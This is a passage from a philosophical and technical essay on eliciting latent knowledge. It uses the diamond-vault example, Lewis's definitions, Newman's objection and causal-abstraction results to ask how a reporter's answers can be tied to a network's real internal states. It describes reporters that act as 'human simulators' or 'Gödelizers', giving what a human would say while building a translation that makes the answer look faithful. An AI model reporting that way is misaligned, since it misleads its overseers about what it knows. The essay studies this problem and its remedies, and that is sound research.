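Without the third clause, all four variables would fit, and the human theory would be as true of a picture or an inspector's opinion as of a diamond. The human simulator, which answers according to m3, would then be using one of four equally good interpretations of the question.

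An entry in *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center's contest for solutions to the vault problem, turns a similar idea into a training method. It considers two worlds in which people would observe the same things. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera. The method rewards reporters that are sensitive to the difference. A human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds, so it gets no reward. But if people see only the footage, a reporter that relies on m4 can also get the reward, because a thief who replays old footage and leaves nothing on the pedestal changes the weight reading.

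m1 and m4 both satisfy all three clauses, like two trios of suspects who both fit the detective's story, so Lewis would conclude that "the diamond is there" refers to nothing. We can do better by using more words that we already understand. Let "removes" mean that something takes the stone off the pedestal, which doesn't mention diamonds. m4 now fails in two cases. Pulling the plug ends m4 even though the stone hasn't moved, and a thief who swaps the stone for a glass copy of the same weight removes the stone without ending m4.

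| Clause | m1 (lattice) | m2 (image) | m3 (verdict) | m4 (weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working camera normally shows it | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| It stays until removed ("removed" still undefined) | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Removal ends it even if the image is unchanged ("removal" still undefined) | fits | fails | fails | fits |
| It stays until something takes the stone off the pedestal | fits | fails | fails | fails |
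| Taking the stone ends it even if the image is unchanged | fits, unless another diamond replaces it | fails | fails | fails |

Once "removes" has a fixed meaning, the clause about staying put also excludes m2 and m3, because blanking the picture doesn't take a stone off the pedestal. But m1 no longer fits perfectly either, because it stays at 1 when a thief swaps in another diamond. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* makes the general point that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none.

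### The state or the role

Functionalism is the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays. In Lewis's version, often called realizer functionalism, "pain" refers to the state that fills the role, which may be C-fibre firing in people and something quite different in a mollusc. Role functionalists hold that pain is the property of having some state or other that fills the role, so a person and a mollusc in pain share that property.

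Lewis compared his view to lotteries, in which "the winning number" picks out 17 one week and 137 another. Similarly, a phrase like "the property of having t1" is ambiguous. It may pick out the property that actually fills the role, or the property that something has in any possible situation if it has whatever property fills the role there.

According to the blog post *Lewis on multiply realizable properties*, Lewis's main reason against the second option was that it is hard to see how this more general property could cause anything. The firing nerves make someone pull their hand off the stove, and it is odd to add that the existence of some state or other in that role also does so. In later work on fragility, he found a way around this difficulty and preferred the general property there. Butterfield and Gomes quote his remark that people sometimes treat this "superficial question" as the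 boundary of functionalism, so he had no idea whether he was a functionalist.

Within a single network, the choice between role functionalism and Lewis's view doesn't affect the answer about the diamond, because both lead to m1. But suppose that after retraining, m1 tracks the humidity in the vault and a new variable, m5, tracks the lattice. A role functionalist would say that the question is still about the same property, which m5 now realizes. Lewis would say that the same description picks out a different state in the new model. On either view, a reporter that still reads m1 is answering the wrong question. Researchers therefore need to keep the clauses as well as the result of their search, so that they can search again.

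### Whose beliefs, and what if they are wrong?

No one introduced the word "diamond" by announcing a theory, and Lewis admitted that the same was true of "pain". He called the story that someone invented mental terms in this way a myth, but possibly a good one, meaning that our words may mean just what they would mean if it were true. To write the theory down, he proposed collecting the platitudes about mental states that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does.

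Common knowledge about diamonds includes that they are hard, that people steal them and that there are convincing fakes. A jeweller also knows how strongly a diamond bends light. Including this would make the definition more precise, but most people who ask about diamonds don't know it. If the definition used each asker's own beliefs, the word would mean something slightly different for every asker. Lewis saw a similar problem with scientists who disagree about the exact value of a constant, since we shouldn't say that they mean different things. He considered defining a term by the theory that first introduced it, but a historian of physics would then know more than a physicist about the meaning of "electron". He also considered using the currently accepted version of the theory, and did not choose between the two. Common knowledge seems the most practical choice for a machine that has to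 answer many people.

Some common beliefs are false, so Lewis did not require all the platitudes to be true. His definition uses a cluster, so anything that makes most of them true satisfies it. With three clauses, "most" means any two. m1 can therefore satisfy the definition even if one clause is mistaken, but a cluster would also admit m2 and m3, because only the clause about removal excluded them while "removes" was undefined. Lewis allowed for platitudes so important that nothing comes close to fitting the theory without satisfying them. His example was the idea that people cannot be wrong about being in pain. The clause about removal could have the same status in the vault.

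Making a clause compulsory can also go badly. Suppose some guards are convinced that the camera is always right, and they make this belief compulsory instead of the clause about removal. The image then fits their theory perfectly, while the lattice stops fitting it as soon as a thief replays old footage. By their definition, a reporter that reads the image counts as truthful. Lewis's method finds what fits a set of beliefs, but it can't show that the guards should have had different ones.

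A name can still refer when nothing fits the story exactly but something comes close. Lewis imagined that the detective had made one small mistake and that Y really went to the attic at 11:37. The story as told is then true of nobody, but it would be perverse to conclude that "Y" refers to nobody. Lewis therefore assigns the names to the nearest realization, provided that it is near enough and no other is equally near. He found this idea hard to analyse but easy to understand. It covers m1 and the swapped diamond, but leaves open how close a realizer must come for the machine's answer to be true.

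Lewis held that if nothing comes close to filling the role a theory gives the term t1, then t1 refers to nothing, and a simple sentence like "a has the property t1" is false. A reporter that followed this rule, attached to a network with no counterpart for diamonds, would answer "no" when asked whether the diamond was still there, even if it was safe, and the owner would think it had been stolen. The reporter should instead say that it found nothing in the network to fit the question.

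There may also be several realizers that nobody can tell apart. Carnap accepted this. He used a logical symbol, Hilbert's ε-operator, that selects some member of a class without specifying which. Gogianu, in *Carnap Sentences and the Newman Problem*, illustrates it with a number a chosen in this way from 1, 2 and 3. We know that a is one of the three, but not whether "a = 1" is true. If "the diamond is there" refers in this way to m1 or m4, the answer is "yes" on ordinary days, when both are 1. But when a thief leaves a glass copy of the same weight, m1 is 0 and m4 is 1, and we cannot say what the answer is. Lewis saw no need to accept such cases, because he thought scientists could reasonably hope that a good theory has only one realization.

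### What the machine and the questioner share

This hope depends on having plenty of terms whose meaning is already fixed. Lewis defended it against John Winnie, who had proved that no scientific theory has a unique realization. In Winnie's proof, an old expression like "is bigger than" must apply as usual to things we can observe, but its application to unobserved things can vary between realizations. Lewis replied that these expressions keep their meaning everywhere, so most of Winnie's realizations don't count. He added that anyone who tried to interpret theoretical terms using only an observation language might well have trouble with multiple realizations, but "his project and his troubles are not mine".

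Someone questioning a machine is much closer to that project. The predictor and the person do share some vocabulary, including pixel brightness and commands to the vault's devices, such as "the robot arm lifts", because the commands are inputs to the predictor. *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that even the human simulator translates the observations correctly and goes wrong only when it fills in what lies behind them. But "working camera", "stone" and "takes off the pedestal" (when a thief does it, say, rather than the vault's own arm) describe neither pixels nor commands. Someone has to find the conditions in the machine model that correspond to these terms, and each of those conditions has rivals, just as m1 does.

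A mistake at this stage is dangerous because the rest of the method can still work smoothly. Suppose researchers match "removes" to any event that changes the weight reading. Pulling the plug then counts as removing the diamond. The weight reading passes the test, and the lattice fails because it survives the pulled plug. Of the four variables, only m4 now fits, and Lewis's deduction yields the bridge law "the diamond is there if and only if m4 is 1".

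Lewis's definitions therefore need some words that are connected to the machine model in some other way. Butterfield and Gomes, who defend the method, agree that we cannot fix what all our old terms refer to just by requiring that what we say with them be true, because that requirement is far too easy to meet.

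## Newman's objection: why structure alone does not fix what a term means

Lewis's method needs some words whose meaning is already settled. Bertrand Russell tried to describe our knowledge of the physical world with hardly any such words, by mentioning only the world's structure. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that such a claim is almost empty, because any large enough collection of things can be organized to have any given structure. His argument uses only elementary set theory, and it applies to anyone who hopes to find the human concept of a diamond in a neural network by matching patterns.

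### Russell's structuralism

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell held that we are directly aware only of percepts, such as sights and sounds, which come at the end of a causal chain from the outside world. We have to infer everything else. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, identify two principles behind the inference, that different percepts have different causes and that relations between percepts correspond to relations between their causes with the same mathematical properties. If three patches look progressively darker, for example, something about their surfaces puts them in the same order, but we don't learn what it is. Russell concluded that we should be agnostic about everything in the physical world except its mathematical properties.

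Newman explained structure with a map that has a dot for each person in a group and a line between two dots whenever those two people know each other. Knowing someone is nothing like being joined by a line, but the two relations have the same structure, because we can pair the people with the dots so that two people know each other exactly when their dots are joined. Mathematicians call such relations isomorphic. If Russell was right, we know the physical world only as well as someone with this map would know the group if nobody had told them that the dots stood for people or the lines for knowing each other.

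### Four objects

If we know only the world's structure, our knowledge amounts to the claim that some relation R gives the world the structure W. Newman proved that any collection with the right number of members can be organized to have that structure.

Suppose a locked box contains four stones, p, q, r and s. One theory says that one stone attracts each of the other three and that there are no other attractions. We can make this true by taking "attraction" to mean the relation that holds of exactly the pairs (p, q), (p, r) and (p, s). A rival theory says that the stones form a chain, each attracting the next. We can make this true in the same way, using the pairs (p, q), (q, r) and (r, s). Both theories are therefore correct about the same box, even though nobody has looked inside.

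This works because a relation, in mathematics, is any set of ordered pairs. Four objects form 16 ordered pairs, counting each object with itself, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, relations between them. Many of these relations have the same pattern and differ only in which stone is in which place, but there are still 3,044 different patterns, and each is the pattern of some relation among the stones.

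Four stones can be given any structure that has four elements. We pair each element with a stone, then define a new relation that holds between two stones exactly when the original relation holds between their partners. The same construction works for any number of objects and for several relations at once. If there are more objects than the structure needs, it occupies only some of them. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis 2003) proves this version.

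Newman thought that whether matter is made of atoms is a real question, to be settled by evidence. But if we can know only the world's structure, we can discover only how many objects there are.

Excluding relations that are just sets of pairs chosen by hand does not avoid Newman's objection. Newman called such relations fictitious, meaning that their only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. Demopoulos and Friedman's *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* explains why distinguishing them from real relations didn't help Russell. In Newman's example, one of four objects is linked to each of the others. If that object is labelled with the Latin letter a and the others with the Greek letters α, β and γ, two objects are linked exactly when their labels come from different alphabets. Anyone can state and check that relation. Labelling can turn any fictitious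 relation into a real one in the same way.

Russell could have required R to be an important relation, but he claimed to know only which things each candidate relates, and that is the same for all of them. Importance would then have to be a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which Newman found absurd. Russell conceded in a letter to Newman that knowledge of the world cannot be purely structural. He said he had been assuming more all along, for example that percepts are continuous in space and time with their causes.

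### What a Ramsey sentence adds

A Ramsey sentence is less vulnerable to Newman's objection than Russell's claim, because it replaces only the theoretical terms with variables and keeps the meaning of the observational terms. In 1985 Demopoulos and Friedman argued that this hardly helps. They claimed that if a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observable things is true, its Ramsey sentence is true as long as there are enough objects.

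The exact result comes from Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004). He used "model" in the logician's sense, for a collection of objects and relations that makes every sentence of a theory true. I will call this a logical model, to keep it apart from the machine model. Ketland proved that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a logical model that meets two conditions:

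- Its observable part is isomorphic to the observable part of the world.
- It has as many unobservable objects as the world has.

The proof that these conditions suffice uses the same construction as the stones example. We pair each observable object in the logical model with its counterpart in the world, and pair the unobservable objects with real ones in any way. We then say that real objects stand in one of the theory's relations whenever their partners in the model do. The resulting relations may be a jumble, but they make the theory true, so the claim that such relations exist is also true.

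Ketland's version corrects a slip in the 1985 claim by showing that a theory can have only true observational consequences and still lack a suitable logical model. His example treats arithmetic as the observable part and adds one new predicate. The theory implies, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the predicate is false of that number, but also that the predicate is true of some number. Everything the theory implies in pure arithmetic is true, but its logical models must all contain extra "numbers", so none of them matches the natural numbers.

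A theory's Ramsey sentence requires only that the theory fit the observations and that the world contain enough things. People often summarize Newman's result as if the second requirement were the only one. In a 2013 post, *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, Ketland calls this a mistake and cites the philosopher John Worrall as someone who makes it. If a theory gets thermometer readings wrong, its Ramsey sentence is false, however many molecules there are. Ketland therefore objects that someone who believes only the Ramsey sentence is hardly a realist about molecules. They believe little more than Bas van Fraassen, whose constructive empiricism holds that accepting a theory means believing only that it fits what we can observe.

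In the vault example, suppose the person and the predictor share only the words for the footage and the commands, and we replace every other term in the human theory with a variable. The resulting Ramsey sentence is true of any predictor whose footage behaves as people expect, provided it has enough internal states. The questioner learns only that the predictor predicts footage well, which they already knew, and not which internal condition corresponds to the diamond.

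### Shuffling the situations

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about ordinary language. If we start from the intended interpretation of every word, shuffle the objects, and let each word apply to the objects that replace the ones it applied to before, every sentence keeps its truth value. In his best-known example, from 1981, "a cat is on a mat" becomes a claim about cherries and trees but is true in the same circumstances.

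We can do this to the small vault by treating its possible situations as the objects. The table uses three of the earlier situations and adds one in which somebody unplugs the weight sensor, so it gives the wrong reading. The last column shows a translation that swaps this situation with the thief's replay.

| Situation | Image shows a diamond (m2) | Weight reading is right (m4) | "The diamond is there", read as m1 | The same, after the swap |
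|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A clumsy theft in plain view | no | no | no | no |
| Somebody unplugs the weight sensor | yes | no | yes | no |
| A thief takes the diamond and replays old footage | yes | no | no | yes |

The two swapped situations have the same image, weight reading and inspector's verdict, and differ only in whether the lattice is on the pedestal. Any general sentence about how diamonds go together with images, weights and verdicts is therefore true under both translations or false under both. For example, both allow the image to show a diamond that is gone. Both also fit the labels for the first two rows, but the scrambled translation gives the wrong answer in the last two, where a person looking at the evidence could not correct it.

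### Training as a search for an interpretation

A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes eliciting latent knowledge as a search for a dictionary. The teacher's answers are a set of sentences, the predictor's network supplies the objects, and gradient descent searches for a dictionary between the two that makes the sentences true. Many dictionaries may do this, but only one is intended. Others are scrambled, and might link "diamond" to whatever the predictor uses to represent eggs. The bigger the predictor is compared with the set of answers, the more room there is for scrambled dictionaries.

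The post assumes that the reporter is an honest translator, which never alters the truth values that its dictionary yields, and argues that honesty isn't enough. A human translating between two languages can get corrections from speakers of both. The reporter gets feedback only from the teacher, so if the teacher makes a mistake, a scrambled dictionary that makes the mistaken answer true will fit the feedback better than the intended one.

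More training data should help, since chance correlations eventually break down and few things in the physical world are perfectly isomorphic, but some bad solutions generalize. A scrambled dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true also makes all their logical consequences true, so testing those consequences won't expose it. The post also describes "Gödelizers", named after Kurt Gödel, who proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has a model, meaning an interpretation that makes them all true. A Gödelizer is a reporter that works out what the teacher would say, then constructs an interpretation of the network that makes it true. It gives the same answers as the human simulator, but each comes with a dictionary that makes it look like a translation.

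The argument is theoretical, and it treats the network as if it thought in neat propositions. It also depends largely on whether the reporter can use a new dictionary for every question, which, according to the post, it will do unless something in the training prevents it. A single dictionary that must work for every scene allows far less freedom, and a preference for simplicity reduces that freedom further. In the small vault, many rules fit the easy training scenes, but only four of them consist of reading a single variable.

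The post proposes two remedies. One is to train the reporter to imitate experts in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour. The experts would explain specified pieces of the network, starting with small ones, and the reporter would learn to explain the network as they do. Training would then reward the reporter for attending to how the network works. The post acknowledges that interpretability still needs much more progress and that the reporter would copy the experts' systematic errors.

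The other remedy is to follow the network's concepts from the moment they form. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers passed it on. Similarly, if researchers know that a predictor is about to train on pictures of cats, they can look for a new component that responds to cats and track it through later training. This could still fail if the network reorganizes its concepts abruptly.

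Both remedies add information that the teacher's answers don't contain. I find the second more promising in principle, because a record of which inputs produced a component is evidence about what it tracks. But it requires access to the whole training process, and the AI may not learn concepts one at a time.

### Finding truth without labels

Experiments on language models have run into the same problem. Burns, Ye, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth inside a network using only a logical property of truth, namely that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". It feeds both to the language model and records the internal activity. It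 then trains a probe, a small function that maps this activity to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe gives p⁺ for the "yes" statement and p⁻ for the "no" statement, training minimizes

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' answers when asked directly.

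Burns and colleagues recognized that the formula still gives a perfect probe a perfect score if the probe swaps 0 and 1 everywhere, so the method does not determine which of its two answers means "true". In their evaluation, they used whichever assignment was more accurate.

In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma, Kenton and colleagues proved that the consistency condition fits an arbitrary feature as well as it fits truth, just as relations can be found among four stones to match any pattern. For any feature that each question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters, p⁺ can be 1 and p⁻ can be 0 when the question has the feature, and the other way round when it doesn't. The two numbers then always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero.

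The proof allows a probe to compute any feature, but real probes are simple functions of the network's activity, so in practice the network's structure partly determines which features they find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also tested real probes. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, probes often sorted the prompts by that word instead of by whether the review was favourable. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, probes often tracked her opinion. The Alice result is a small-scale case of what Christiano and colleagues feared, a probe that reports somebody's opinion instead of the truth.

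A later approach, described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner, Somani and colleagues, 2025), searches for a set of labels in which a language model can predict each label from all the others, with some added rules of logical consistency. On tests of mathematical correctness and truthfulness, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones. The method failed when the intended concept, such as a personal preference for poems about the sun, was not already prominent in the model.

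The failure makes sense because requiring mutual predictability selects whatever concept is most salient to the model. It does exclude an arbitrary sorting of the questions, because the model cannot predict one label from the rest. In today's language models, which learned from human writing, the most salient concept is often truth as people understand it. On questions where people are systematically wrong, "what people would say" might be just as salient, and nothing in the method favors truth.

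### Ways to rule out the scrambles

Philosophers have proposed several ways to escape Newman's result. *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument* (Smithson 2017) reports the common complaint that these replies give up the spirit of structural realism, the modern descendant of Russell's view. Someone questioning an AI can ignore this complaint, because they aren't defending structural realism and can use any information that helps.

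Lewis replied to Putnam that some properties are more natural than others, and that an intended interpretation should assign natural properties to our words. For example, being made of carbon is more natural than being either made of carbon or weighed on a Tuesday. Putnam objected that any extra condition on reference only adds more sentences for a scrambled interpretation to make true. Lewis answered that naturalness is a condition on the interpretation itself, not another sentence to interpret. Schwarz argues in *Lewis on magnetism* that this was never Lewis's considered theory of meaning, though other scholars disagree.

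If the Ramsey sentence's variables range only over natural properties, Newman's theorem no longer applies. But *Ramsey equivalence* (2016) shows that this restriction can make the test too strict. Suppose that according to one theory something is F, and according to another something is not G, where G means "not F". The two theories describe the same facts. Yet if the only natural property is one that everything has, the first theory's Ramsey sentence, "there is a property that something has", is true, while the second's, "there is a property that something lacks", is false. The same could happen with a network that has a variable for "the pedestal is empty" and none for "the diamond is there". A search restricted to the network's own variables would find no translation for "the diamond is there", although adding "not" to the existing variable would give one. If we allow combinations of variables,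 we have to decide how complicated they can be.

For a neural network, the nearest equivalent of naturalness is a preference for simple conditions on the internal activity. This preference eliminates Newman's jumbles, such as the scrambled translation in the table, which has to give the opposite answer to m1 whenever the image shows a diamond, the inspector vouches for it and the weight reading is wrong. It does little to eliminate the human simulator, because the inspector's verdict, m3, is as simple as m1.

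Another reply is to keep more of the vocabulary fixed. Ketland's proof also replaces mixed terms, which relate observable things to unobservable ones, and it treats "larger than" as three separate relations, depending on whether we can see both, one or neither of the things compared. As Frigg and Votsis explain, Pierre Cruse thought this division artificial, since a molecule can have the shape of an octahedron in the same sense as a box. If words like this keep their meaning everywhere, the original theorem fails, but Peter Ainsworth proved a similar one. A Ramsey sentence can then specify which observable relations hold among unobserved things, but it still gives no information about the relations whose names we replaced. *Ramsey equivalence* makes the general point that Newman's problem applies to exactly the part of the vocabulary that we replace.

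Keeping a term's ordinary meaning fixed helps a great deal if we can do it. If "takes the stone off the pedestal" keeps its ordinary meaning, the scrambled translation fails, because under that translation the diamond is still on the pedestal after the thief has taken it. But someone still has to match the phrase to a condition in the network, as in Lewis's method.

Appeals to causation begin with Russell's letter. Votsis argues that we abstract a structure from the relations between our percepts, rather than picking it out as whatever satisfies our theory, and that it belongs to the particular relations that caused them. He compares this with counting 133 objects and 123 objects, where arithmetic alone gives the total but counting the actual objects still tells us something about the world. The causal link gives a reason why one relation rather than another is the intended one, but that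 reason is no longer purely structural.

Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggested adding phrases like "it is physically necessary that" to the language of the theory, to rule out relations that merely happen to fit. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, replies that this effectively requires the restriction to privileged properties that they had rejected. More recently, *Relational Observables, Quiddities, and Structural Realism* (2025) defends a view on which observable things are what they are because of their place in the world's structure. If so, we cannot separate the observable parts from the rest to write the Ramsey sentence, and Newman's objection in its usual form doesn't arise. This view still doesn't tell a researcher which variable in an AI's model represents the diamond.

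Another reply, Lutz's (2017) *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, questions how much Newman proved by distinguishing two readings of Russell's claim. If the claim replaces all non-logical terms with variables, it amounts to a count of objects. On the other reading, our knowledge is far from trivial because it picks out a definite structure, and we know how the objects are related but not which object is which.

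The second reading suits neural networks well, because researchers can record the actual relations instead of only asserting that some exist. Suppose we take as given what each command does to the machine model. Unplugging the sensor on an ordinary day changes the weight reading and leaves m1 alone. People believe that unplugging a sensor doesn't remove a diamond, so the scrambled translation, under which the diamond vanishes at that moment, is wrong. The only scrambles this doesn't rule out are symmetries, which are exchanges that leave every given relation unchanged.

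If a vault has identical left and right pedestals, each holding a diamond, and a predictor treats the two sides exactly alike, then swapping the variables for the two diamonds, along with the cameras, sensors and commands for each side, would preserve every regularity in the model. Structure alone therefore could not show which variables stand for the left diamond, but one labelled scene in which a thief takes that diamond would. Large models of an irregular world probably have few exact symmetries of this kind, and researchers have sometimes matched two vocabularies by structure alone.

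But this reply depends on knowing which relations are given. Roman Frigg has argued that one object can have several non-isomorphic structures. A network, for example, can be described by its individual numbers, by directions in its activity or by larger components, and each description yields different relations. Researchers can test a description by changing an internal value and seeing what else changes, which is closer to Votsis's causal reply than to pattern-matching. Even then, they need to limit how complicated the map from human words to internal activity can be, because a theorem about alignment maps shows that without a limit, almost any network passes the test.

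## Mapping concepts onto neural networks with causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of how researchers could show, by changing values inside a network and running it again, that the network carries out a simpler computation described in human terms. It expresses the requirement for a bridge law as an equation, but it faces a version of Newman's problem.

### Causal models and interventions

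A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of certain other variables. A variable whose rule uses no other variables is an input. If the dependencies contain no loops, we can run the model by setting the inputs and computing the other values in order. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its units, each of which holds one number. We can also turn part of the human theory into a causal model by writing down what people think causes what.

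*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a circuit of three equality gates as its example. The circuit has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 if they differ. B2 does the same for A3 and A4, and C does the same for B1 and B2. So C is 1 when both pairs match or both pairs differ. Psychologists have long used tasks of this kind, with pairs of shapes or faces, to test whether children and animals can compare relations as well as objects.

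An intervention replaces a variable's rule. For example, we can hold B2 at 1 whatever A3 and A4 are. The inputs stay the same, and the model recomputes C from the new value. An interchange intervention takes the new value from another run of the same model. We run the model on a source input and record the value of some variable, then run it on a base input with that variable held at the recorded value.

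### The defining condition

Let L be the detailed model, such as a network, and H the simpler one, such as the circuit. Causal abstraction needs two translations. The function τ (tau) turns a full set of values for L's variables into values for H's variables, and ω (omega) turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The condition is that for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

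Here L_i is L after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all the variables. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the circuit and run the circuit. The two results must agree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, gives the example of computer hardware that works on bits of memory and the assembly code it runs. The code leaves out most of the hardware's detail but still correctly describes what happens.

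The function τ is a set of bridge laws, since it maps states of L to values of H's variables. With no intervention, the condition requires H's rules to hold for L's translated values, which is close to what Nagel meant by derivability. Interventions add hypothetical cases, so a bridge law for "diamond" should match what the machine model contains today and also give the right result for what would happen if somebody took the stone.

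In the small vault, this excludes some candidates that fit every ordinary observation. Suppose the predictor works out whether the lattice is on the pedestal (m1), then computes the image, the inspector's verdict (m3) and the weight reading from that. On an ordinary day, we force each candidate for "the diamond is there" from 1 to 0 and run the rest of the model. People expect that taking the diamond away will change both the image and the weight reading, and forcing m1 to 0 changes both. Forcing m3 to 0 changes only what the inspector would say, so the variable that the human simulator reports fails the test. The image and the weight reading also fail, because changing either one leaves the other unchanged.

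### A network that implements the circuit

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the condition with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes four inputs, x1 to x4, each 0 or 1, and computes

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3),

g1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), g2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), g3 = h1 + h2, g4 = h3 + h4,

y = max(0, g1 + g2 − 0.99 × g3 − 0.99 × g4).

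The sum h1 + h2 is 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they differ, and h3 + h4 does the same for the second pair. If exactly one pair matches, g1 + g2 and g3 + g4 are both 1, so y is 0.01. If both pairs match, every term is 0. If neither does, g1 + g2 is 0 and the subtraction makes the total negative, so y is again 0. (The two weights of 0.99 have to be subtracted. If the network added them, it would get this last case wrong.)

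Four bridge laws connect the network to the circuit:

- A1 to A4 are x1 to x4.
- B1 is 1 if and only if h1 = h2.
- B2 is 1 if and only if h3 = h4.
- C is 1 if and only if y = 0.

Nothing in the circuit corresponds to g1, g2, g3 or g4. The table shows an interchange intervention on B1, which in the network means replacing h1 and h2 together.

| Run | x1 to x4 | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | y | B1, B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
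| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base, with h1 and h2 from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

Both unmodified runs give "no", but the mixture gives "yes", as the circuit predicts when B1 and B2 are both 0. We can leave each of B1 and B2 alone or fix it at 0 or 1, which gives 144 cases across the 16 inputs. The network and the circuit agree on all of them.

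They stop agreeing if we set h1 and h2 to values that no input produces. If we force both to 1 while the second pair match, h1 equals h2, so the bridge law implies that the first pair match too, and C should be 1. But y is 0.02, which means C is 0. The theory allows for this because τ can be undefined for values that never occur. The bridge law B1 is therefore reliable only for states the network reaches by itself.

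### Alignment maps

Trained networks are rarely this tidy, because gradient descent usually spreads each piece of information over many units. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a network trained on the equality task. The researchers could not find groups of units that played the roles of B1 and B2, but succeeded after rotating the space of a layer's activity. We can picture the activity of a 16-unit layer as a point in a 16-dimensional space. A rotation describes the same points with new axes, so each new variable is a weighted mixture of the old ones.

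An alignment map is a function, like this rotation, that re-describes a network's activity in new variables without losing information. To intervene on one of the new variables, researchers apply the map, change the variable, convert the result back to ordinary activity and let the network continue. The usual method for finding the map, distributed alignment search, runs many interchange interventions and adjusts the map by gradient descent so that the network's answers match those of the high-level algorithm as often as possible. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of matches on test cases.

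A change of variables that looks harmless can turn one circuit into another. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that computes D1, whether A1 and A2 match, and then computes D2, the final answer, directly from all four inputs. No variable in it records whether A3 and A4 match. But D1 and D2 are equal exactly when A3 and A4 match, so replacing D2 with a new variable that is 1 in that case gives the original three-gate circuit. The interventions become awkward, though, because holding the original circuit's B1 at 1 requires holding D1 at 1 and also replacing D2's rule with one that depends only on A3 and A4.

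Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that this circuit implements the three-gate algorithm in a minimal sense, but they acknowledge that many people will feel strongly that it does not.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if alignment maps can be as complicated as we like. They proved that a suitable map then exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

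- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could list them one after another. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, there is some pattern of activity that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to have one unit for each variable of the algorithm, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
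- The network solves the task.

The last assumption limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs. The theorem implies that a network's correct answers are consistent with every account of how it reaches them, provided the network is large enough for that account.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are realistic. They prove that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption at the start of training, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but earlier tests suggest that language models can produce nearly every word in their vocabulary.

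The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time. The inputs are countable, so only countably many activity patterns can arise in a layer. There are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each pattern its own value on every new variable. The value of any one new variable then identifies the input and any earlier interventions, and a lookup table can match it to the value the algorithm assigns to B1 for that input.

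An interchange intervention then puts a serial number from one run among the numbers from another. This creates a combination that no ordinary run produces, and the map has not yet assigned an activity pattern to it. The algorithm determines which answer should follow, and by the third assumption some activity pattern makes the network give that answer. There are more such patterns than the construction can use up, so the map can assign an unused one to each new combination. The network then gives the required answer, and the construction moves on to the next layer.

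As in Newman's construction, the structure comes from the mapping. The network contributes only enough distinct states and the ability to produce every answer. Geiger and colleagues connect the result to an older dispute in the philosophy of mind. Putnam and John Searle had argued that on loose definitions, almost any physical object carries out any computation. Philosophers such as David Chalmers hoped that causal requirements would prevent this, but the theorem shows that causal requirements alone do not.

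### What trained maps can do

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. Their first experiment used a network with three layers of 16 units on the equality task, with each of the four items given as four numbers. They compared an alignment map that left the units unchanged, a linear map that used rotations or reflections, and a non-linear map that was a reversible neural network. For each candidate algorithm, they trained on 1.28 million interventions and tested on 10,000 more.

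Two of the algorithms begin by comparing pairs. One computes both comparisons separately, and the other computes only the left one and then the answer. With linear maps, the accuracy of both algorithms dropped substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its comparisons. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect for both algorithms in every layer, so the results gave no reason to choose between them.

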